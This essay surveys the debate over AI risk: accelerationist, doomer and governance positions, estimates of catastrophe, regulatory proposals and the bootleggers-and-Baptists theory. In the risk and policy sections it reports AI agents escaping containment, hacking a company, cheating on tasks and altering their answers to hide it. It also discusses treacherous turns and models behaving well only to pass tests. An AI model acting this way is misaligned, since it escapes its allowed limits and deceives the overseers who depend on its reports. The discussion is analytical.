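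Accelerationists add that past panics about technology were mostly wrong. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Andreessen wrote that electric light, cars, radio and the internet had all provoked panics. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a similar complaint in September 2026, saying that all of Geoffrey Hinton's predictions had been wrong. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) covers an interview in which Huang said that predictions of doom "are hurtful". Huang has a point about at least one forecast. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them, but hospitals still employ radiologists.

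But a record of false alarms is weak evidence about a disaster that can happen only once. If a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so history would contain no such case however great the danger had been. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, also argue that AI changes too quickly and unpredictably for older technologies to be a good guide. They quote a sceptic who observes that nobody rushed to regulate aeroplanes before engineers knew how to fly them, and reply that AI is already in use. Their survey sorts objections by the mistake each supposedly makes, so it is more a collection of rebuttals than a neutral account. Still, some past warnings about technology were right, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol.

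Hinton defended his record in an interview with the *Guardian* in October 2026. He said that a few years earlier people had treated the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another as fantasy, "and it's all happened" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*).

Accelerationists borrow an idea about regulation from the economist Bruce Yandle. When American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol, Baptists supported the ban out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. Andreessen thinks AI regulation likewise has both sincere supporters and "bootleggers", executives who want rules that small rivals and open-source developers can't afford to follow. An expensive licence protects incumbents whatever its supporters intended.

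Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying rules only to developers who spend more than a certain amount on computing power, so that the largest companies bear most of the cost. Some of the problem remains, because a start-up that wants to build the most capable systems must eventually cross the threshold.

Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the economist Tyler Cowen object to early rules for another reason, which Cosmos Institute summarises as a preference for learning by experience. They think nobody can predict the next few years of AI well enough to write good rules, and that bad rules are hard to repeal. Courts, standards bodies and individual states can instead respond to specific harms as they appear. This approach is sensible for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it does little to answer people who expect that society would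 not survive the first serious failure.

The remaining argument is that a country that slows down merely lets a rival go first. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. This argument can persuade even people who think AI is very dangerous, because they may still prefer that their own side build it.

Yoshua Bengio rejects that reasoning in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to AI researchers. He thinks neither America nor China is ready to build advanced AI safely, so winning the race would offer no protection. Yet the historical example in his letter partly supports the accelerationists. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and within a year the plan failed because neither side would leave the race first. Hinton is more hopeful. He argues that because all countries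 want to stop AI from replacing people, they will eventually cooperate, though perhaps not in time.

### Four kinds of accelerationist

Andreessen's techno-optimism keeps people in charge. He admires entrepreneurs and engineers, whom he calls "builders", and opposes stagnation and the regulators he blames for it. In his 2023 essay, he describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and says it has no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster does. He wants a much richer version of the present, possibly spread across other planets.

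Effective accelerationism rests on physics, or at least on an analogy with it. Its founders published their principles in 2022, mostly under pseudonyms, and the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", was later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They argue that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. Life is one such form, and they treat civilisation, markets and AI as others. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" by building larger and more intelligent civilisations, and they profess no special loyalty to biological life. This conclusion doesn't follow from the physics, because the fact that something tends to happen doesn't show that it should.

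People who argue from national rivalry value speed only as a way to win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI could arrive by 2027 and that the United States had to keep its lead over China. He also wanted AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely and expected the government to take over the most advanced work. Verdon's followers, who favour open publication and distrust central control, would strongly oppose both. Aschenbrenner would also have far less reason to hurry if China stopped developing AI, whereas Andreessen and Verdon would want to continue.

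A few people would welcome AI successors to humanity. Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), argued in a 2023 talk that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children". The comparison makes the idea easier to accept, since most parents are glad when their children surpass them.

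Whether Sutton's argument holds depends partly on whether the machines would be conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers has put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at 25%, according to Cosmos Institute, while the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks language models have no plausible path to consciousness. If Seth is right and later systems are similar, a civilisation of machines might be brilliant but unable to enjoy anything it achieved. Even conscious successors might care about nothing that people value. The argument also gives existing people little reason to consent to being replaced.

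### The case for alarm

The people whom accelerationists call alarmists begin with the claim that capable AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend. Growiec and Prettner set out several reasons to expect this:

- Nick Bostrom's orthogonality principle holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be a kind one.
- The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any open-ended goal gives a system reason to protect itself, gather resources and improve its abilities.
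- Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone tries hard enough to maximise it. Gross domestic product, for example, is a rough guide to human flourishing, but a machine told to maximise it might sacrifice flourishing to do so.
- Training can instil a different goal from the one developers specified, which researchers call a failure of inner alignment.

None of this requires a malicious machine or user. For instance, a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Hinton says AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

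Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind think this reasoning suits the AI of the 2010s better than today's. Researchers in that decade imagined systems whose only values were those a programmer wrote into them. A language model learns by predicting human writing, including what people praise and condemn, so it has to represent those judgments. According to Law, later training selects among tendencies that human values have already shaped.

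Law's reply fits a model trained only to predict text better than one that developers have also repeatedly rewarded for completing tasks. During 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that September, he said that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had altered their answers to hide it. These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can pursue aims their makers did not want, but weaker evidence of a path to extinction, because the agents were trying to succeed at a task and people found out what they had done.

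The next step in the argument is that a large enough failure could be irreversible. Engineers normally learn from accidents, but people who had lost control to a more capable system couldn't go back and correct the design. As Hinton told the *Guardian*, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." This point is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Bostrom have each also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while people can still correct it and pursues its real goals once they can't.

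Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a more hopeful view in a 2019 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before any catastrophe, and expected people to learn from those failures. He put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports his view, since it alarmed people without killing anyone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who later resigned from Anthropic in protest, thinks the attack made agreements between American companies to slow down more likely.

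Someone who expects a treacherous turn can answer that the visible failures come from systems not yet clever enough to hide them. This may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test, because bad behaviour counts as a warning and even good behaviour may be a disguise. Huang's complaint that extinction forecasts are not based on science, made in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*, is strongest against this argument. Interpretability research, which tries to infer a model's aims from its internal activity, could in principle supply the missing evidence, although Yudkowsky considers it inadequate.

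The last step in the argument is that companies might avoid disaster if they had enough time, but competition keeps them from taking it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that every leading company spends too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Growiec and Prettner see the same pressure outside the AI labs. Firms that wait for slow human decisions will lose business to firms that let AI decide, so people could gradually hand over control without any machine rebelling.

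Competition can also reward safety, since customers avoid products that misbehave. Even Huang says that AI companies should not release systems they don't control. Coxon told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure would do later. The market probably discourages failures that customers notice, but it gives a company much less reason to spend money preventing an unlikely disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers.

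### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's X thread, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior figures expressed more fear in private than in the press. The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

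He explained why people with such fears kept working. In his view, many at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. Those at Anthropic had, he thought, but they believed that no other company would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. Coxon called this a "hubristic gamble". Their reasoning closely resembles the accelerationists' argument about a rival state, with a rival company instead.

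Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", in a reply quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, added that senior employees were generally the most worried. Some coverage misattributed Hubinger's figure to Coxon, whose thread contains no probability.

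The statements are good evidence that these people are sincere. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. It is harder to judge whether they are right. They see models before the public does, but Axios conceded that outsiders have no way to check warnings this vague. Anthropic has also long attracted people who worry about AI, so agreement among its staff partly reflects who it hires.

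Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon had frightened the public without telling anyone what to do. Coxon did make proposals. He hoped that companies would agree to pace their work, said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, and urged researchers to demand different conditions. But ordinary readers of his post could do little about any of these, so Forlini's criticism is partly fair.

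Other researchers responded to similar fears by making different career moves. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he wrote about it, and was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to advance gradually and people to make it safe, announced that he was joining the safety team at OpenAI's nonprofit. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

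On 8 October Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He wrote that he had once made the same mistake, playing down the risks for years because he wanted to continue work he loved. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to release. He invited people to join groups such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

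Bengio admitted that there are real reasons to stay at an AI company, since employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. If everyone who shares his fears resigned, the companies would probably continue with less worried staff. In *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton asks whether to join the company that worries most about safety and hope it gets there first, or try to slow everyone down. Kennedy places him firmly in favour of slowing down. Hubinger, whose estimate of the danger is much the same, publicly supported a colleague's warning while still working at Anthropic.

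### From ten per cent to near-certainty

The press calls both Yudkowsky and Hinton doomers, but they disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Published estimates of this probability, known as p(doom), also cover different events and time periods.

| Person | Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Near-certain | Everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques |
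| Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Hinton | 9 September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | Human extinction |
| Christiano | September 2026 | "Meaningful risk" | Irreversible loss of control very soon |
| Bengio | 8 October 2026 | No figure | Any risk of catastrophe is unacceptable |
| Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20%, a range he has given before | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades |

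Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, so a person could accept it and still have a low p(doom) overall because they expect governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Hubinger's and Hinton's figures look alike but may imply different levels of danger. A 10% risk per decade, if it stayed constant for three decades, would come to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which is well above Hinton's range. But the two men could agree if the risk is concentrated in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence.

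In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the risk above 50%, but that his 10–20% estimate took account of people he knew who thought it lower. His timeline has changed more than his estimate of the risk. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now perhaps within 10. He also said that nobody knows how to calculate the probability and that an answer of 1% would be silly. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone who cannot calculate a probability has little basis for ruling out a low one.

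Huang dismisses the 10–20% figure as "not grounded on science". Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. An accelerationist could answer that a very sick person might board it if it were the only way to reach a hospital. Hinton's comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks humanity can wait for safer AI without suffering serious harm in the meantime.

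Bengio's position depends much less on the exact number. In 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, but in his October letter he gives no estimate and insists that no level of risk is acceptable. Taken literally, that standard would rule out nearly every powerful technology. It is more plausible as a claim about who may impose a risk on whom, since nobody has asked the public whether it wants to take this one.

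### What the opponents share

Both camps expect AI to transform the world soon, which separates them from most other groups in the debate. Growiec and Prettner collect forecasts of when AI will be able to do every economically valuable task. The forecasts range from 2027 to 2047, and leading voices in both camps tend to favour the earlier dates. The physicist David Deutsch thinks language models are leading researchers away from AGI because such models can't invent explanations that go beyond their training data. On his view, nobody knows how to build the kind of AI that Andreessen and Yudkowsky are arguing about.

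People who share this forecast want very different policies. Hinton and Bengio want governments to be ready to license advanced AI, order pauses and make companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. PauseAI, a protest group, wants an international ban on training runs above a set size until researchers know how to align the systems. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide shutdown enforced by treaty. Opponents call all of them alarmists, although Hinton and Bengio, unlike Yudkowsky, would let companies keep building.

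"Accelerationist" covers just as wide a range. People sometimes call Ball and Cowen accelerationists because the two oppose early regulation, but both think AI carries real risks, and Cosmos Institute distinguishes them from Andreessen and e/acc. Andreessen thinks machines will remain tools, while Sutton expects them to succeed humanity. On that question Sutton is closer to Yudkowsky, who also thinks superintelligent machines would replace people but wants to stop anyone from building them.

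## Governance advocates and critics who put present harms first

Three members of the US Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, for different reasons. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes all three. Jacobs, a California Democrat, was worried about models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, thought companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" and wanted states to still be able to set their own safeguards. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited a growing number of expert warnings.

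People with very different views of what is wrong with AI can be governance advocates, because the label describes the remedy they support. Some want to prevent a catastrophe, while others want to stop harms that are already happening. Others think AI is an ordinary technology that existing institutions can mostly handle, or want the law to adapt gradually as problems appear.

### Preventing a catastrophe

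People who fear that humanity will lose control of AI usually support testing, licensing or a pause. A simple testing rule lets a developer release a model unless somebody finds a danger. Licensing keeps the model off the market until its developer persuades a regulator that it is safe enough. A pause stops everyone from training a more powerful model until researchers meet some condition, such as finding a reliable method of alignment. Someone who expects a treacherous turn will probably want more than testing, because a clever enough model might recognise a test and behave well just to pass it.

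Fear of losing control also leads to rules about what companies do before they release anything. A system that can escape or design its own successor could be dangerous as soon as the company's staff start using it, whereas a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms patients only after release. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, when AI can train a more powerful successor without human help. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that some people expect this as soon as the summer of 2027. They quote Paul Christiano, who sees roughly a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current course.

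Some governance advocates want governments to "pace" AI, for example by capping the share of its computing power that a company may use for research and development. Pacing is milder than a pause because work would continue at a slower rate.

Cosmos Institute notes that PauseAI wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a treaty between the United States and China, because a rival country could keep developing AI during a pause. Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit on training runs would become less effective over time unless governments kept lowering it.

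### Existing harms and corporate power

Critics who put present harms first can make their case without a forecast, as Timnit Gebru's early research shows. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, tested three programs already on sale that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Anyone with a suitable set of photographs could have found the problem before the programs went on sale.

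Gebru also objects to AGI for a reason unrelated to whether it will arrive. She and Émile P. Torres argued in 2024 that engineers test a product against its intended purpose, and a system meant to do anything has no definite purpose to test it against. They prefer that developers build systems with a clear, limited purpose. A law requiring this could keep every general-purpose model off the market, which would be stricter than most proposals from people who fear extinction.

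The AI Now Institute, a research group co-led by Amba Kak, concentrates on corporate power. In 2023 it and two other advocacy groups published a set of principles called *Zero Trust AI Governance*. The groups wanted regulators to enforce existing laws immediately, adopt simple bans that are hard to evade, and make companies prove at each stage that their systems do no harm. The title reflects their view that voluntary commitments are worth little. Kak has also advised the US Federal Trade Commission and India's telecommunications regulator.

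In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp explain why AlgorithmWatch, a group based in Berlin and Zurich, doesn't organise its work around superintelligence. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating AGI as inevitable, because people then debate how to align it rather than whether anyone should build it. They also object to calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by an enormous number of future people. In these calculations, even a 1% chance outweighs any harm to people alive now, and the apparent precision hides the fact that the 1% is a guess.

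The second objection works well against longtermism but less well against someone like Geoffrey Hinton. A 1% chance of killing the 8.2 billion people alive today amounts to 82 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Müller and Spielkamp can still say that nobody knows whether 1% is right, but the path to disaster they describe is equally hard to quantify. On that path, violations of human rights erode democracy until societies can no longer cooperate against grave threats.

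Their remedies are fairly concrete. AlgorithmWatch develops methods for assessing how a system affects people's fundamental rights, and wants those affected to take part in the assessments. It also investigates data centres, the working conditions of people who train AI, and discrimination by algorithms. It examined chatbots during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that their safeguards against misinformation didn't reliably recognise regional candidates. A developer testing only for catastrophic abilities would probably have missed this.

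### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) proposes a policy and forecasts that AI will transform society over decades, because people and organisations change more slowly than laboratories advance the technology. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the whole production floor, not just replace a steam engine with a motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption most where mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

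Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm and recover from it. Their example is phishing, in which thieves use email to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A model often can't distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. Email filters and banks have more of the information needed to stop the theft, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the defence there. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

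Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing and most restrictions on openly available models. They argue that such restrictions get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and concentrate AI in a few companies. If most of an economy relies on two or three models, one flaw could affect all of it at once. Narayanan and Kapoor share AI Now's concern about concentrated power, but would not give a regulator the authority that many people worried about catastrophe want.

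Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable. Narayanan and Kapoor replied later in 2025 that they meant neither, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies and had large effects that few people foresaw. That November they published a joint article with forecasters whose scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI rapidly automating its own development. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company. Their disagreement is now easier to test because both groups have said what would count as a break with normality.

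The evidence a year later is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published signs that AI is speeding up their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI is unusually easy to use in an AI laboratory, because the staff are experts and an error in an experiment rarely hurts outsiders. Hospitals may still take years to adopt the same models. But slow adoption also makes resilience harder, because attackers would get the newest models immediately while hospitals and banks were still improving their defences.

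### Learning from courts, standards and disclosure

Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen would rely on courts and standards bodies instead of early rules. They also favour disclosure, which would require companies to tell the public what they know about their products so that customers, journalists and courts could act on it.

Ball opposes early rules, but he doesn't oppose every statute and has drafted one himself. Its definitions distinguish between offering a model's parameters for download, releasing them with the code and training data under an open licence, running the model on the developer's own servers, and installing it on users' devices. The difference matters for a policy of learning from mistakes because a company can correct a model on its own servers overnight but can't recall parameters that other people have already downloaded.

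Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm before anyone sues, but the incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a company of that value had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $10 billion. But the company could lose only what it was worth, so its expected loss would be at most $1.3 billion, and a purely self-interested owner would spend far too little on prevention.

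The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution: when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Ball prefers to protect developers from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse if the developers accept oversight by private certifiers and meet the certifiers' standards.

### The same model under four regulators

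Suppose a company has finished a model that can work for days without supervision. The model once escaped from its test environment. The company plans to run it on company servers and sell access to employers, who will use it to screen job applicants. The table shows roughly what a regulator would do under each view.

| Regulator's main aim | Before release | After release | Likely reason to stop the model |
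|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a catastrophe | Test for deception, escape and the ability to improve AI, starting before staff use the model | Monitor it and order a halt if new dangers appear | Nobody can explain the escape |
| Protect people from existing harms | Assess the effects on applicants' rights and involve the groups affected | Audit hiring decisions and give rejected applicants a way to complain | It discriminates |
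| Build resilience | Require a public account of the escape and limits on the model's access to other systems | Leave hiring to employment regulators, and collect reports of incidents | A specific use is unsafe |
| Adapt gradually | Require the company to publish its safety plan and known failures | Let courts award damages and standards bodies revise good practice | Evidence of real harm |

The model could easily pass one review and fail another. A regulator concerned only with catastrophe might approve it if the company fixed the escape, even if the model still marked down older applicants. One concerned only with discrimination might approve a version that made fair hiring decisions but whose escape nobody understood.

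One government could combine several of these reviews, but it would have to decide where to spend limited staff and money and how much delay to accept. An employment regulator can investigate a hiring tool while people use it, but a regulator who fears losing control of a model will want it tested before people use it.

### What officials have to decide

Officials who apply the law needn't belong to any of these groups. An AI regulator can enforce a legal duty without estimating how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

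The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. An official can check most of these duties without deciding whether AGI is near. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public safety and to fundamental rights, so it includes some of Yoshua Bengio's concerns and some of AlgorithmWatch's.

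Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act is not a licensing system, because developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers models that companies use only internally.

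Officials can run a strict system while their government opposes regulation. In August 2026 the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for advanced models but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The White House's task force on AI, the SI Force, has since given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Sorting by stated philosophy would put this administration near the accelerationists, but a company waiting for its informal permission might see little difference between that and waiting for a licence.

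### Three American bills

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ a good deal in how much officials could demand.

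| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who would check the model | What the developer would face |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | The developer, with the Commission able to run its own evaluation | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised proposal | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
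| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards, liability and possible limits on pace |

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the original version set duties by developer size. All developers of frontier models, the most advanced kind, would have to publish a report on each model's abilities, intended uses and risks. Large developers would also have to tell the government about catastrophic risks from their models, including those used only internally. The November revision, which Trahan released without her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Of the three, the FRONTIER Act is the closest to Ball's preference for disclosure,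 although its power to block models goes beyond that.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard for years about an existential threat from AI. He also argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and shouldn't repeat the mistake. A critic who puts present harms first could accept the argument about social media without accepting the one about existential risk.

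Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grew and to keep meaningful human oversight. In practice, it could ban fully automated AI research. The draft therefore combines the catastrophe-prevention view of testing with the liability that gradualists favour.

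California may act before Congress does. On 18 November a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January.

The three bills would do little directly about biased hiring tools or data workers' pay. A critic who puts present harms first might support any of them, or see them all as proof that Congress has given frontier models too much attention.

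### Capture, bad timing and weak enforcement

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Accelerationists who complain of regulatory capture suspect large companies of wanting strict rules. The draft raised the opposite concern, since a company can also benefit from weak rules, especially if a weak federal law takes away the pressure for a stronger one.

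Müller and Spielkamp worry about influence through ideas and staff. They point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access, but not that the adviser changed the senator's mind.

Governance advocates can answer that regulatory capture is a reason to design rules carefully, since companies also have influence where there are no rules. The July FRONTIER Act would have required verification organisations to disclose their funding and avoid conflicts of interest. The SAFE AI Act would use government testers, who don't depend on developers for business. They might still hope for well-paid jobs at the companies they inspect, so neither arrangement removes the problem entirely.

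Whether the rules come too early, as Ball and Cowen object, depends partly on when they would take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. If that annual rate stayed constant, the chance over 18 months would be 1 − (2/3)^1.5, or about 46%. Someone who accepts that estimate will think the bill is dangerously slow, while someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away will see less reason to write the rules now.

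Governance advocates usually answer the charge that regulation is premature by proposing to put general duties in the statute and let a regulator update the details. Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act "is built to adapt as the technology changes". This approach reduces the risk of locking in a bad technical rule, but it gives officials more discretion, which people who distrust regulators want to avoid. Congress could limit that discretion by making the powers expire unless it renewed them.

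Critics who doubt that governments can enforce such laws have a good example in the July FRONTIER Act, which relied on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, license the verifiers and oversee their work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the position was created only by one line in the definitions section. Congress could fix the drafting easily enough, but finding staff who can evaluate frontier models would be harder because AI companies want to hire the same people.

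Penalties may also be too small. The July bill set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could bring a fine of up to $365 million, about 0.03% of Anthropic's value when it went public. A company in a close race might decide to pay. It would have more to fear from an order blocking its model, and the fines would add up if officials found several violations at once.

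Officials can act only on violations they know about, and a model that a company uses internally may leave little evidence outside it. On-site government evaluators and protection for employees who report problems would help. Neither would help with a developer in a country that has no such law, or with a model whose parameters are already on thousands of private computers.

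## Profiteers: classifying people by motive

The label "profiteer" describes a person's suspected motive for speaking, not their position on AI risk. Critics have accused both people who warn of extinction and people who dismiss the warnings of profiteering. An opponent can answer an accelerationist by arguing that delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, but calling someone a profiteer doesn't identify a position to rebut.

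Since nobody accepts the label, anyone who wants to draw up a list of profiteers has to infer membership from shareholdings, funding and conduct.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a job reviewing proposed American regulations. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalls his surprise that companies didn't always oppose expensive rules, and that some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He concluded that businesses often want regulation because it can protect them from competitors and new technology.

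Yandle named his "bootleggers and Baptists" theory after two groups who supported Sunday closing laws for opposite reasons. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, from 1999, he argues that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. Baptists give it a public justification, while bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Baptists might have liked a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers had no use for one because they wanted less competition, not less drinking.

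One of Yandle's examples is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States, because a power company that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner fuel. Pollution harmed people's lungs regardless of who made money from the scrubbers, so the coal producers' gain doesn't show that the environmentalists were wrong about pollution.

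Marc Andreessen applies the theory to AI rules in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He accepts that the Baptists are sincere ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), but he thinks the bootleggers, in this case executives who want to shut out smaller rivals, usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew much larger.

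Andreessen also stretches the theory. He says that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, but Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself. A university researcher may well benefit from public concern about AI, but gains nothing when a licensing law keeps a start-up out of the market. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence of paid critics. It led to Stanford researchers who had studied AI's possible benefits as well as its dangers and found both.

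The theory works just as well for campaigns against regulation. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, finds the pattern everywhere in government but adds that which moral argument succeeds depends on who is in power. Promises to cure cancer or beat China might persuade an administration that dislikes regulation. People who sincerely hope for those things would then be the Baptists, and investors and chipmakers would be the bootleggers.

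### The accusation in every direction

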